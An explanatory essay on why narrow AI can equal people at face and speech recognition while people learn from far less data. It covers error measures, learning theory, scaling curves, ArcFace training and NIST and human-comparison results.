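# Why narrow AI can match people at recognising faces and speech while people learn from far less data

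## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A face recognition system compares photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A speech recognition system turns a recording into text. Both are narrow AI, meaning AI trained and tested for one kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives chess programs and classifiers of animal species as other examples, and contrasts them with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. General capability here means the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including ones the learner did not prepare for.

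Narrow AI and people can be compared on final performance, meaning how few errors a learner makes once it has finished learning, and on how much data the learner needed to get there. The best face matchers now outperform most people at deciding whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, after training on millions of photographs. People can learn from far less data. A child can recognise a new teacher the day after meeting her, and can pick up a new word after hearing it a few times.

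A learning curve, which plots error against the amount of training data, shows both how accurate a learner becomes and how much data it needs. Suppose learner A makes errors on 10% of test items after 20 examples, then improves slowly to 8% and stays there. Learner B still makes errors on 40% of items after 20 examples, needs 50,000 to reach 10%, and gets down to 1% after five million. A leads for at least the first 50,000 examples, but B ends up more accurate, and neither fact can be inferred from the other. Learning curves usually flatten, and the error that remains however much data the learner has is called irreducible error. Some of it comes from the test itself, where a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to identify or the answer key may be wrong.

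### Training a neural network

Nearly all current face and speech systems are neural networks. A neural network is made of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network on faces, engineers give it a photograph labelled with the person's identity. The network computes an answer, a formula measures how far that answer is from the correct one, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated for the whole collection of photographs, often several times, and nobody writes rules about facial features. The engineers then freeze the weights and test the network on photographs that were not in the collection, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

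A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. The usual alternative is pretraining, in which engineers first train a network on a large, general dataset and then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples. Adaptation starts with weights that already respond to edges, textures or speech sounds, so the network has less left to learn.

Pretraining is one source of a prior, which is whatever a learner assumes about a task before seeing any data from it. A prior need not be conscious or correct. Designers can also build one into a model. A convolutional network, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes for both images and sound, slides one small set of weights across the entire input. This design assumes that a useful pattern may appear anywhere, so the network does not have to learn the same edge separately for each part of a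 picture. People also have priors, some inherited and some from earlier learning.

### Two error rates for faces

A face recognition system usually outputs a similarity score. It converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists, and then computes how close two lists are. In face verification, which checks whether two images show the same person, the operator picks a threshold and the system accepts every pair that scores above it.

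The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. In a toy test with eight pairs, the four same-person pairs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four different-person pairs score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
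| 0.35 | 50% (0.6 and 0.5 get in) | 0% |
| 0.55 | 25% (0.6 gets in) | 25% (0.4 stays out) |
| 0.75 | 0% | 50% (0.7 and 0.4 stay out) |

All three rows show the same system at different thresholds, and each time one error rate falls, the other rises. This is why Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), holds that no single percentage can describe a system's accuracy, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

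The right threshold depends on the use. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that a good balance might let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and shut the owner out once in 100,000. To compare systems fairly, the tester has to fix one of these two error rates. In one comparison, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that one different-person pair in 100,000 is accepted as a match, then compares the algorithms' rates of false non-matches. To measure false matches, NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is a harder test than pairing people at random.

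Face identification, which searches a gallery of known people for the person in an image, can make the same two errors, whose rates NIST (2019) calls the false positive and false negative identification rates. A larger gallery creates more chances for a false match. If a system makes one comparison per person in the gallery, a false match rate of one in 100,000, which is harmless for unlocking a phone, produces about ten false matches per search in a gallery of a million.

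Comparisons with people often use a measure that needs no threshold, because thresholds are awkward to apply to human participants. AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair is scored as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy test has four same-person pairs and four different-person pairs, which gives 16 comparisons. The same-person pairs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all four different-person pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than the pairs at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than those at 0.6 and 0.5. The same-person pair therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons, an AUC of 0.875. The same calculation works for a human participant who rates each pair on a scale from "surely different" to "surely the same". However, AUC averages over every possible threshold,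 including many that no border agency would use, so two systems with nearly equal AUCs may still behave quite differently at a strict threshold.

### Word error rate

For speech the standard measure is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript using as few changes as possible, then counts the words substituted, deleted and inserted:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

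Suppose the speaker said "call my sister before the train leaves tonight" and the system wrote "call my my sister before a train leaves". The second "my" is an insertion, "a" for "the" is a substitution, and the missing "tonight" is a deletion. Three errors over the eight words spoken give a word error rate of 37.5%. Insertions count as errors but don't add to the number of words spoken, so the rate can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "no" and the system writes "oh no no", the rate is 200%.

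The formula is simple, but scorers must first decide which differences count as errors, such as "one hundred dollars" in the transcript where the reference has "$100". They commonly convert both texts to a standard form, and Jurafsky and Martin list typical rules for numbers, contractions, spelling and fillers such as "um". Different rules can give the same transcript a different score. The measure also treats all words alike, so missing "Tuesday" counts the same as missing "of". Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that a 9% error rate over eleven sentences of similar length could mean that one word in every eleven is wrong, or that ten sentences are perfect and one is missing entirely.

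Speech recognition systems are scored against a reference transcript. If the speaker was reading aloud, the script can be used to check the words, but a transcript of conversation can only be checked against another human transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that human transcripts contain errors, so some of the errors counted against a system may be the transcriber's.

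### Human parity

A system reaches human parity when its error rate on a given test is no higher than that of a stated group of people. Whether it does so depends on which test and which group are chosen. If five people have error rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20%, their average is 8%, so a system with an error rate of 7% has reached parity with the group's average, although three of the five people make fewer errors.

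*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who work with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Instead of a single human score, the results would give the percentage of that sample which the system outperforms. This seems a sensible default for broad mental abilities. For a trade such as transcription or passport checking, comparison with people who do it for a living is more demanding, and a system may well match the general sample years before it matches the professionals.

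*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) shows how many details must be specified when measuring human performance. A human error rate of 4% on telephone conversations had circulated widely, but when the team at Microsoft looked for its origin, they found only a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. They included the test recordings in the weekly workload of a commercial transcription vendor without comment. One transcriber wrote each text from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. The transcribers were given the same short segments as the machine, from one side of the call at a time, which made the job easier because the speakers were separate but harder because the other half of the conversation was missing. The same transcribers would very likely have made fewer errors with the whole call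 and more time, which would have set a different human level.

The result of a comparison depends as much on the test material as on the people tested. According to Jurafsky and Martin, speech is harder to recognise when the vocabulary is larger, when people are talking to each other rather than to a machine, when the microphone is further away, when there is more noise, and when the speaker's accent differs from those in the training data. Matching people on audiobooks therefore does not show that a system can match them on noisy recordings or conversation.

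### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little task data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance from a given starting point. It is not a property of the learner alone, because measuring it requires specifying the target performance, the unit of data and the starting point.

Comparing how many examples two learners need requires first choosing a target error rate. Learners A and B from the earlier example reached 10% error after 20 and 50,000 examples, so at that target A is 2,500 times as efficient. At a target of 5% there is no ratio, because A never reaches it. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, avoid this problem by holding the data fixed and computing the accuracy gained per training image. A learner that rises from 33% to 51% correct over 36 images gains half a percentage point per image. This is a reasonable measure,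 but it captures the rate of improvement rather than the data needed to reach a target, so a learner may look efficient over a short course of training without ever becoming accurate.

The ratio between human and machine data can shift by several powers of ten depending only on how the data is counted. Switchboard, a well-known collection of telephone calls between strangers, contains 2,430 conversations, which come to 240 hours or about three million words. Many speech systems take in sound as one reading every hundredth of a second, which makes the same collection more than 86 million readings. Visual data is even harder to count. A child who watches a face for one minute has had one encounter, sixty seconds of vision, or 1,500 images if the eye is treated as a camera running at 25 frames a second, with nearly all of those images copies of each other. Repetition raises the same problem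 for machines, since a network that goes through 36 photographs six times has had either 36 samples or 216.

Most of the disagreement is about when to start counting a learner's examples. Suppose a network pretrained on a million general photographs learns a new species of bird from 50 more. It needed 50 examples if we count only those used to add the species, or 1,000,050 if we count all its training. Both counts are defensible, and the same choice arises when a 40-year-old birdwatcher learns a new species. Few-shot learning, which means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples, normally describes a learner with a lot of earlier experience. So does in-context learning, in which a trained model uses examples in its input to do a new task without any change to its stored weights.

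One remedy is to bring the starting points closer together. Huber and colleagues taught people and networks to sort computer-generated objects that neither had seen before. The networks had already been trained on a large set of ordinary photographs, as a rough stand-in for what an adult knows about objects. Both groups received the same still images and the same corrections, and the researchers dropped a participant who began above chance. An adult's prior experience is still hard to match. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) recommends comparing people and networks along the whole learning curve, on identical examples, but concedes that it is difficult to establish what examples people receive as they grow up.

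A prior also helps only with data it fits. *DELAUNAY* (2022), a paper on using abstract art to test human and machine learning, raises the possibility that people would be slow to learn categories of QR codes or near-random patterns, and would end up memorising them, because nothing in their experience of the natural world applies. If that is right, the claim that people learn from few examples may hold only for familiar kinds of material, such as faces and words.

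## How large datasets can replace prior knowledge on a fixed task

Prior knowledge narrows the range of answers a learner has to consider. Examples also narrow it by ruling out answers that do not fit them, so a learner with little prior knowledge can make up for it with more data. Learning theory can quantify how much more data it needs.

### The price of a weak prior

A hypothesis is a complete rule that a learner might adopt. For a system that compares faces, it would give "same" or "different" for every possible pair of photographs. Suppose a learner considers a finite set of H hypotheses, one of which is correct, and always picks one that fits every training example. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, prove that it reaches an error of at most e, with confidence 1 − d, if it has at least this many examples:

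(1/e) × (ln H + ln(1/d))

The confidence is never complete because a random sample may be unrepresentative. The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error above e. It gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − e, so its chance of getting m independent examples all right is below (1 − e)^m. There are at most H bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them does so is at most H × (1 − e)^m. The formula gives enough examples to reduce that chance to d.

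For an error of 1% (e = 0.01) and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), a learner with a strong prior that considers 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, needs about 1,700 examples. This is 100 times the sum of ln H, which is 13.9, and ln(1/d), which is 3.0. A learner with a much weaker prior that considers 2^1,000,000 hypotheses needs about 69 million examples, or 41,000 times as many, for the same guarantee.

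The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of H, which can be measured in bits, as in course notes from the University of Washington. Each extra bit doubles the number of hypotheses and, at 1% error, requires about 69 more examples. An engineer who builds in one correct fact that halves the set of hypotheses reduces the number of examples needed by the same amount.

If no hypothesis in the set is correct, the learner needs more examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a bound for this case, in which the learner tries to come within e of the best hypothesis available. With the same million hypotheses and the same e and d, the bound is about 350,000 examples instead of 1,700.

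These are worst-case guarantees that hold for any distribution of examples, and real networks do much better. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained image classifiers with up to 121 million weights on at most 800,000 photographs. If each weight takes 16 bits to store, the first bound guarantees only that the largest network's error is below about 170,000%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. The networks' error actually fell steadily as photographs were added. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts that the standard theory does not seem equipped to explain why deep networks do so well on new cases. The bound is still useful for showing how more data can make up for less prior knowledge, but it poorly predicts how much data a network will need.

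### The Bayesian reading

The bound treats all hypotheses alike, whereas a Bayesian learner gives each one a prior probability and revises it as examples come in. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bound that replaces ln H with ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the hypothesis the learner ends up with. If all hypotheses have the same prior probability, P is 1/H and the bound is unchanged. A learner with an uneven prior can consider an enormous number of hypotheses and still learn quickly, provided it gives the correct one a relatively high prior probability.

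Suppose that each example doubles, on average, the odds in favour of the correct hypothesis. A learner that starts at odds of one to a thousand reaches even odds after about ten examples, and one that starts at one to a billion reaches them after about thirty. The second learner's starting odds are a million times worse, but it needs only about twenty more examples to make up the difference. After a hundred examples, both are practically certain, so the prior's large early influence has almost disappeared. The exception is a learner that gives the correct hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, because doubling zero still gives zero.

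Networks may beat the worst-case bound partly because even a network with random weights does not have a flat prior. Goldblum and colleagues found that untrained language models already favour simple sequences, such as a short repeated pattern. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well on new cases although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, and a bound based on a preference for simple rules came close to the networks' actual error. This is good evidence for small networks trained on tables, but it does not show how much of a large speech model's performance the same preference explains. Either way, a network trained from scratch has some prior about faces or words, though a weak one.

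### No free lunch

A strong prior saves data only if it suits the task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and predicts from earlier mornings whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. One forecaster guesses "tasty" on the first day and then always expects the same as yesterday. She is right every time if all three bowls are tasty, and wrong every time if they are bad, tasty, bad. Another also starts with "tasty" but then expects the opposite of yesterday. He is right every time if the bowls are tasty, bad, tasty, and wrong every time if all three are bad. Every forecasting rule gets one history entirely right and one entirely wrong, makes a single error on three and makes two errors on the other three, so its average error rate over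 all eight is one half.

The computer scientist David Wolpert concluded from results like this that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average gives all histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world where past mornings carry no information about the next one and nobody could learn anything. They defend a weaker claim, that any rule which works from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a quantitative version. If a learner sees fewer than half of all possible inputs, there is some task on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more, though another learner would make no errors.

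A prior that speeds learning on some problems slows it on others, and no prior helps on every problem. This doesn't mean that every task needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues point out that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike nearly all of the datasets in Wolpert's average, so a general preference for simple rules can help on many of them.

### Learning curves in practice

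Since the bounds are such poor forecasts, researchers measure learning curves instead, by training networks on larger and larger samples of the same data. The results usually come close to this formula:

error = E + B/D^b

D is the amount of training data and E is the irreducible error. The remaining error, B/D^b, is reducible, where B sets its starting size and b sets how quickly it falls as D grows. Some versions, recorded in the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), add a second term for model size.

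Halving the reducible error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times as much for b = 0.5 and about 12 times for b = 0.28. Each further halving requires the same multiple, so at b = 0.28 two halvings take about 140 times the original data.

Theory mostly predicts an exponent b of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues usually found values between 0.07 and 0.35. For speech, they trained two quite different designs on up to 11,940 hours of recordings. Both gave a b of about 0.30, which means that halving the error takes ten times the data. Networks that predict the next word in a text had a b of 0.066, which would mean about 39,000 times the data. The formula fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, their image classifiers did little better than guessing.

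Hestness and colleagues could not explain these exponents, and they found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. More recent work qualifies both points. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the curve for text to two measurable properties of language. *GSLM2* (2026) compares models that learn a language from audio. Redesigning the component that turns sound into discrete units coincided with a rise in b from 0.040 to 0.055, while another design change mainly shifted the curve down. That rise in b would cut the data needed for one halving from about 34 million times as much to about 300,000 times as much. The estimates rest on only five training sizes, so factors this large are rough extrapolations.

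### Curves that meet and curves that cross

The table gives the error of three invented learners, all with b = 0.5. The first has a strong prior that suits the task (E = 2%, B = 20%). The second has a weak prior (E = 2%, B = 400%). The third has a strong prior that is partly wrong (E = 5%, B = 20%).

| Training examples | Strong, suitable prior | Weak prior | Strong, partly wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
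| 100 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.02% | 2.4% | 5.02% |
| 100,000,000 | 2.00% | 2.04% | 5.00% |

The first two curves start 38 percentage points apart and end almost together. The weak learner needs 400 times as much data to reach any given error along the whole curve, so the gap closes only because so little reducible error is left. The third learner has lower error than the weak one for roughly the first 16,000 examples and higher error after that.

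Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's error in two. Estimation error comes from having too few examples to find the best hypothesis in the set the learner can choose from, and it shrinks with more data. Approximation error is the error of that best hypothesis, and more data does not reduce it. Their example is a learner that judges papayas by colour and softness. If taste also depends on something else, such as where the fruit grew, the learner will still make errors after seeing a million papayas. A learner therefore needs more data if its prior makes the right answer seem unlikely, and if its prior excludes that answer, its error will also stay higher however much data it gets.

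A network that is too small has the same problem, because its few weights cannot represent the best rule. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a network with 87 million kept improving for longer. Goldblum and colleagues found that a small image network did better on small datasets and a larger, more flexible one did better on a large dataset. When they combined the two networks and penalised reliance on the flexible one, the combination did well on both small and large datasets. A prior that favours some rules without excluding others therefore seems safer when the amount of data is unknown.

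### A published curve for speech

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe Whisper, a speech recognition system from OpenAI. To test how much the amount of data mattered, they trained the same medium-sized network on subsets ranging from 0.5% to 100% of their recordings. The hours in the table cover all languages and tasks, and the English column shows averages over 12 test collections.

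| Hours of training audio | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

In the English column, the error levels off early. If about 9.8% is irreducible, the rest roughly halves with each doubling of the data until almost none is left. The multilingual error falls by a little over a fifth with each doubling up to 54,486 hours. At that pace it would have reached about 16% on the full dataset, but it fell only to 29.2%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small or trained too briefly to use all the data, or that the benefit of adding data may be running out. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, so the 9.8% may be a limit of this network rather than of the tests.

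A pretrained model starts much further along the learning curve. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) starts from a model that already got more than half the words right in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Training it on one hour of Kinyarwanda recordings didn't help, leaving the word error rate at 47.6%. Fifty hours brought the rate down to 12.5%, which was most of the improvement, while 200 hours brought it to 9.8% and 1,000 hours to 7.7%.

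### When data can do this work

Data can make up for weak prior knowledge if the task is fixed, labelled examples are plentiful, the test cases resemble the training cases and there is a clear measure of error. Matching people is also much easier on tasks where people make a fair number of errors.

Old examples become less useful when the task changes. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) gives a case from brain implants that turn neural activity into words. Error fell along the usual curve as the training set grew to 8,800 trials, but the paper warns that such curves assume stable data, and the electrodes in an implant drift. Last year's recordings therefore come from a slightly different task than today's, and a learner that needs years of recordings can't collect enough before the older ones go out of date.

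When each halving of the error takes ten times as much data, people soon cannot label enough examples by hand. Whisper's developers instead gathered audio that already had transcripts on the internet. Next-word prediction needs no separate labels, because the text already contains the answer. The answers must still be mostly right. Whisper's training set for translation seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh, more than it had for French or Spanish, but most of those recordings were actually in English. Its Welsh translations were much worse than 9,000 hours of data would suggest.

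The bounds and curves above also assume that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model tuned on audiobooks. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on a test of clearly read audiobooks, but on 13 other test collections the audiobook model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. More audiobooks would probably have done little to close that gap, because they would have lacked the accents, noise and interruptions of the other recordings.

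Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce some measure of error. People largely agree on what counts as an error in matching photographs or transcribing words, but much less on what counts as one in a letter of condolence. The choice of measure also affects how fast the model seems to improve. Hestness and colleagues found that halving their image classifiers' error took about nine times the data when they scored a single guess, but about four times when they accepted a correct answer anywhere in the top five guesses.

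The last condition is that people make a fair number of errors on the task themselves. Suppose a speech system has a word error rate of 20% after 1,000 hours of training, with b = 0.3 and no irreducible error, an assumption that favours the system. If people make errors on 5% of the words, the system catches up at about 100,000 hours, which a large company can collect. If people make errors on only 0.1%, it needs about 47 billion hours, or more than five million years of continuous speech. Face matching and transcription meet all five conditions fairly well, and this one in particular, since people make many errors when matching photographs of strangers and transcribing telephone calls.

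## How face recognition systems learn, and how they compare with people

An airport gate has to check travellers whose faces were not in its network's training data, so the network must measure how alike two faces are, not just name the people it was trained on. Developers train it to name the people in a set of photos, then discard the naming output and use the embeddings it produces to compare faces.

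### From photograph to decision

A detector, usually a small neural network, first finds the face in the photograph and marks a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and cuts out a small square, often 112 pixels wide. This alignment removes differences unrelated to identity, such as a tilted head or the distance from the camera. If the detector marks an eyebrow as an eye, the face in the square will be misaligned, which makes every later step less reliable.

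A second, larger network converts the square into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In the systems that Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) tested for *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, the list typically had 512 numbers. Such a list defines an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. If the system scales all arrows to the same length, they differ only in direction, and two faces count as alike if their arrows point in nearly the same direction.

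The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. For arrows of length one, the system calculates this by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If each face had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, a right angle. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but Noyes and colleagues note that they seldom fall much below 0.

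The last step is to set the threshold. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.356 for one open model, which corresponds to a false match rate of one in 10,000. That is an angle of 69 degrees, which is stricter than it sounds, because in 512 dimensions two arrows pointing in random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. Only about one random pair in 10,000 would score above 0.16. The threshold has to be more than twice that because strangers' embeddings are not random. Many strangers share a sex, an age group or an ancestry, which brings their arrows closer together.

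### Training with a margin

The training set consists of photographs labelled by person, often covering hundreds of thousands of people. During training the network has an extra final layer, which holds one arrow for each of those people, called a class centre. The network names the person in a photograph by finding the centre at the smallest angle to the photograph's embedding. The standard measure of error for this task is

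loss = −ln [ e^(s·cos θ) / (e^(s·cos θ) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j)) ]

Here θ is the angle between the embedding and the correct person's centre, and the sum runs over the angles θ_j between the embedding and everyone else's centres. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the network gives to the correct person. The fixed number s, commonly 64, turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability.

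This loss trains the network to name people correctly but leaves each person's embeddings too loosely grouped. Suppose a photograph lies 45 degrees from the correct centre and 65 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The cosines are 0.71 and 0.42, and with s at 64 the correct person gets a probability above 99.9999%. The loss is then almost zero, so training barely adjusts the weights further. Yet two photographs of the same person, each 45 degrees from the centre but on opposite sides, would be 90 degrees apart, the same as for photographs of two random strangers.

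ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, adds a margin m to the correct angle:

loss = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j)) ]

A common value for m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Adding it to the 45 degrees in the example gives 74 degrees, whose cosine of 0.28 is below the wrong centre's 0.42. The probability of the correct person drops to about 0.01% and the loss jumps from almost zero to 9. The two centres would tie at 36 degrees, so training continues until the photograph lies well within that angle of its own centre. Over millions of photographs, the margin pulls each person's embeddings into a tight bunch and opens gaps between the bunches. Engineers add the margin only during training, so the system compares unmodified angles when in use.

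After training, developers discard the layer of class centres and keep the part that produces embeddings, because the people the system will have to recognise, such as travellers at an airport gate, are unlikely to be in the training data. The embeddings work on new people because the training data contains so many identities that the network cannot separate them well by memorising an odd detail of each person's photographs, such as a red scarf. It does much better with features that stay the same when one person's lighting, pose and age change but differ from person to person, and those features are just as useful for recognising strangers.

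This argument guarantees nothing about faces unlike those in the training set, and only tests on new people can show how well it holds. Where it does hold, a network that needed millions of photographs to learn about faces in general can add a new person from one, so once trained it is a few-shot learner too. The operator stores a single embedding of the new person's face, and the network's weights do not change.

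### Accuracy in NIST's tests

Before deep learning, face recognition fell short of what governments typically require, which is to miss fewer than 5% of same-person pairs while accepting at most one different-person pair in 1,000 (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*). NIST now tests algorithms at settings up to a thousand times stricter. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs from police, visa and border files, some of which cover more than a million people.

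The table gives NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, taken from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which competes in the tests. The last two columns show the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm missed. NIST lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers, but some algorithms don't have results in every test.

| Photographs compared | Different-person pairs accepted | Best algorithm | Median algorithm |
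|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

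Twelve years of ageing make no difference to the best algorithm. The kiosk pictures are harder because no operator supervises them, and many people look down or stand partly out of the frame. The best algorithm still finds about 97% of the matches in these pictures.

A buyer may get an algorithm much less accurate than the best. On border photographs, the median algorithm misses 17 times as many people as the leader. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm that ranked 112th on those photographs earlier in 2026 missed 1.08% of people. Two products from one company can also differ widely. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) describes an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC that prepared embeddings much faster than another NEC algorithm but missed twenty times as many people.

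Searches need much stricter settings than one-to-one checks because each person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. NIST's largest gallery now holds 12 million people. If each comparison is an independent chance of error, an algorithm that raises a false alarm in only one in 1,000 searches of that gallery can wrongly match no more than about one in 12 billion pairs of different people.

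The leading algorithms come close to such standards. In July 2024 ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported that NEC's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15%, with false alarms in one search in 1,000. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first on the 12-million gallery and had cut its errors on searches with border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's account of its own ranking, but it fits the trend in the one-to-one results.

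No group of people has a comparable score, because measuring a false match rate of one in a million would take many millions of human judgements, which is impractical. Researchers instead give people and algorithms a few dozen difficult pairs of faces and compare their AUCs.

### Tests against people

P. Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues ran the first large comparison with working professionals in 2018. Their 184 participants included 87 trained facial examiners, who compare faces for police and courts, and 13 super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The other 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students had no training with faces. Everyone rated the same 20 very hard pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, as did four networks developed between 2015 and 2017. The best network did as well as the trained examiners. Phillips said the best algorithm three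 years earlier would have been level with an average student. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) added the 20 pairs to its regular tests of algorithms.

Two later studies used a similar design with different pairs. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) used a professional examination from a European network of forensic institutes, with 13 same-person pairs and seven different-person pairs. They tested 16 examiners, 19 forensic laboratories working as teams, 37 super-recognisers, 106 novices and ten open-source neural networks. Noyes and colleagues used 20 pairs in which one face wore a mask, and tested 61 examiners, 39 professional teams, 84 members of the public and six algorithms.

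| Group | Uncovered faces, mean AUC (Towler and colleagues) | Masked faces, median AUC (Noyes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 0.762 | 0.65 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.880 | not tested |
| Individual examiners | 0.910 | 0.88 |
| Professional teams | 0.974 | 0.95 |
| Algorithms | 0.876 | 0.98 |

On uncovered faces, the networks were clearly better than the novices and clearly worse than the laboratories. Their ranking relative to examiners and super-recognisers means little, because Towler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among these three groups. The test had 13 same-person and seven different-person pairs, so an AUC rests on 91 comparisons and each contributes about 0.011. The gap between super-recognisers and networks is less than half of that. The ten networks were also free research models, and the companies at the top of NIST's tables sell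 stronger ones.

On masked faces the median algorithm did better than the professional teams, though again not significantly. None of the six algorithms was designed for masks. Three of them (AdaFace and two systems from British universities) separated the pairs perfectly, while FaceNet scored 0.97, VGG2 0.96 and a version of ArcFace 0.88. The three that made errors dated from 2019 or before. Masks may still matter, since Noyes and colleagues mention that some algorithms did very badly when NIST had them compare two masked faces.

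The AUC also does not show what kinds of errors people make. In the examination with uncovered faces, a large share of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same person" answers, which can send an innocent person to prison. The examiners made no such errors, and they called nearly 10% of their comparisons inconclusive, compared with 0.27% for the super-recognisers.

### Why the ranking changes from test to test

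How researchers choose the pairs can decide the result. Noyes and colleagues started with 120 pairs, some showing one person twice and others showing two look-alikes, and removed those that reviewers found easy. They then tested the remaining 57 on 50 volunteers and kept the 20 hardest, on which the volunteers had scored 51%, about chance. Choosing the pairs that people find hardest will produce low human scores, but it lowers an algorithm's score only to the extent that the algorithm finds the same pairs hard. It probably also lowered the scores of examiners and teams, because they are human too.

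Merino and colleagues, by contrast, chose pairs that were hard for a version of ArcFace to score. They then shrank one photograph in each pair to imitate a security camera image. With 30 pixels between the eyes, 100 untrained people got 66.2% of the pairs right and the network got 96.9%. This is stronger evidence for the algorithm because the choice of pairs put it at a disadvantage.

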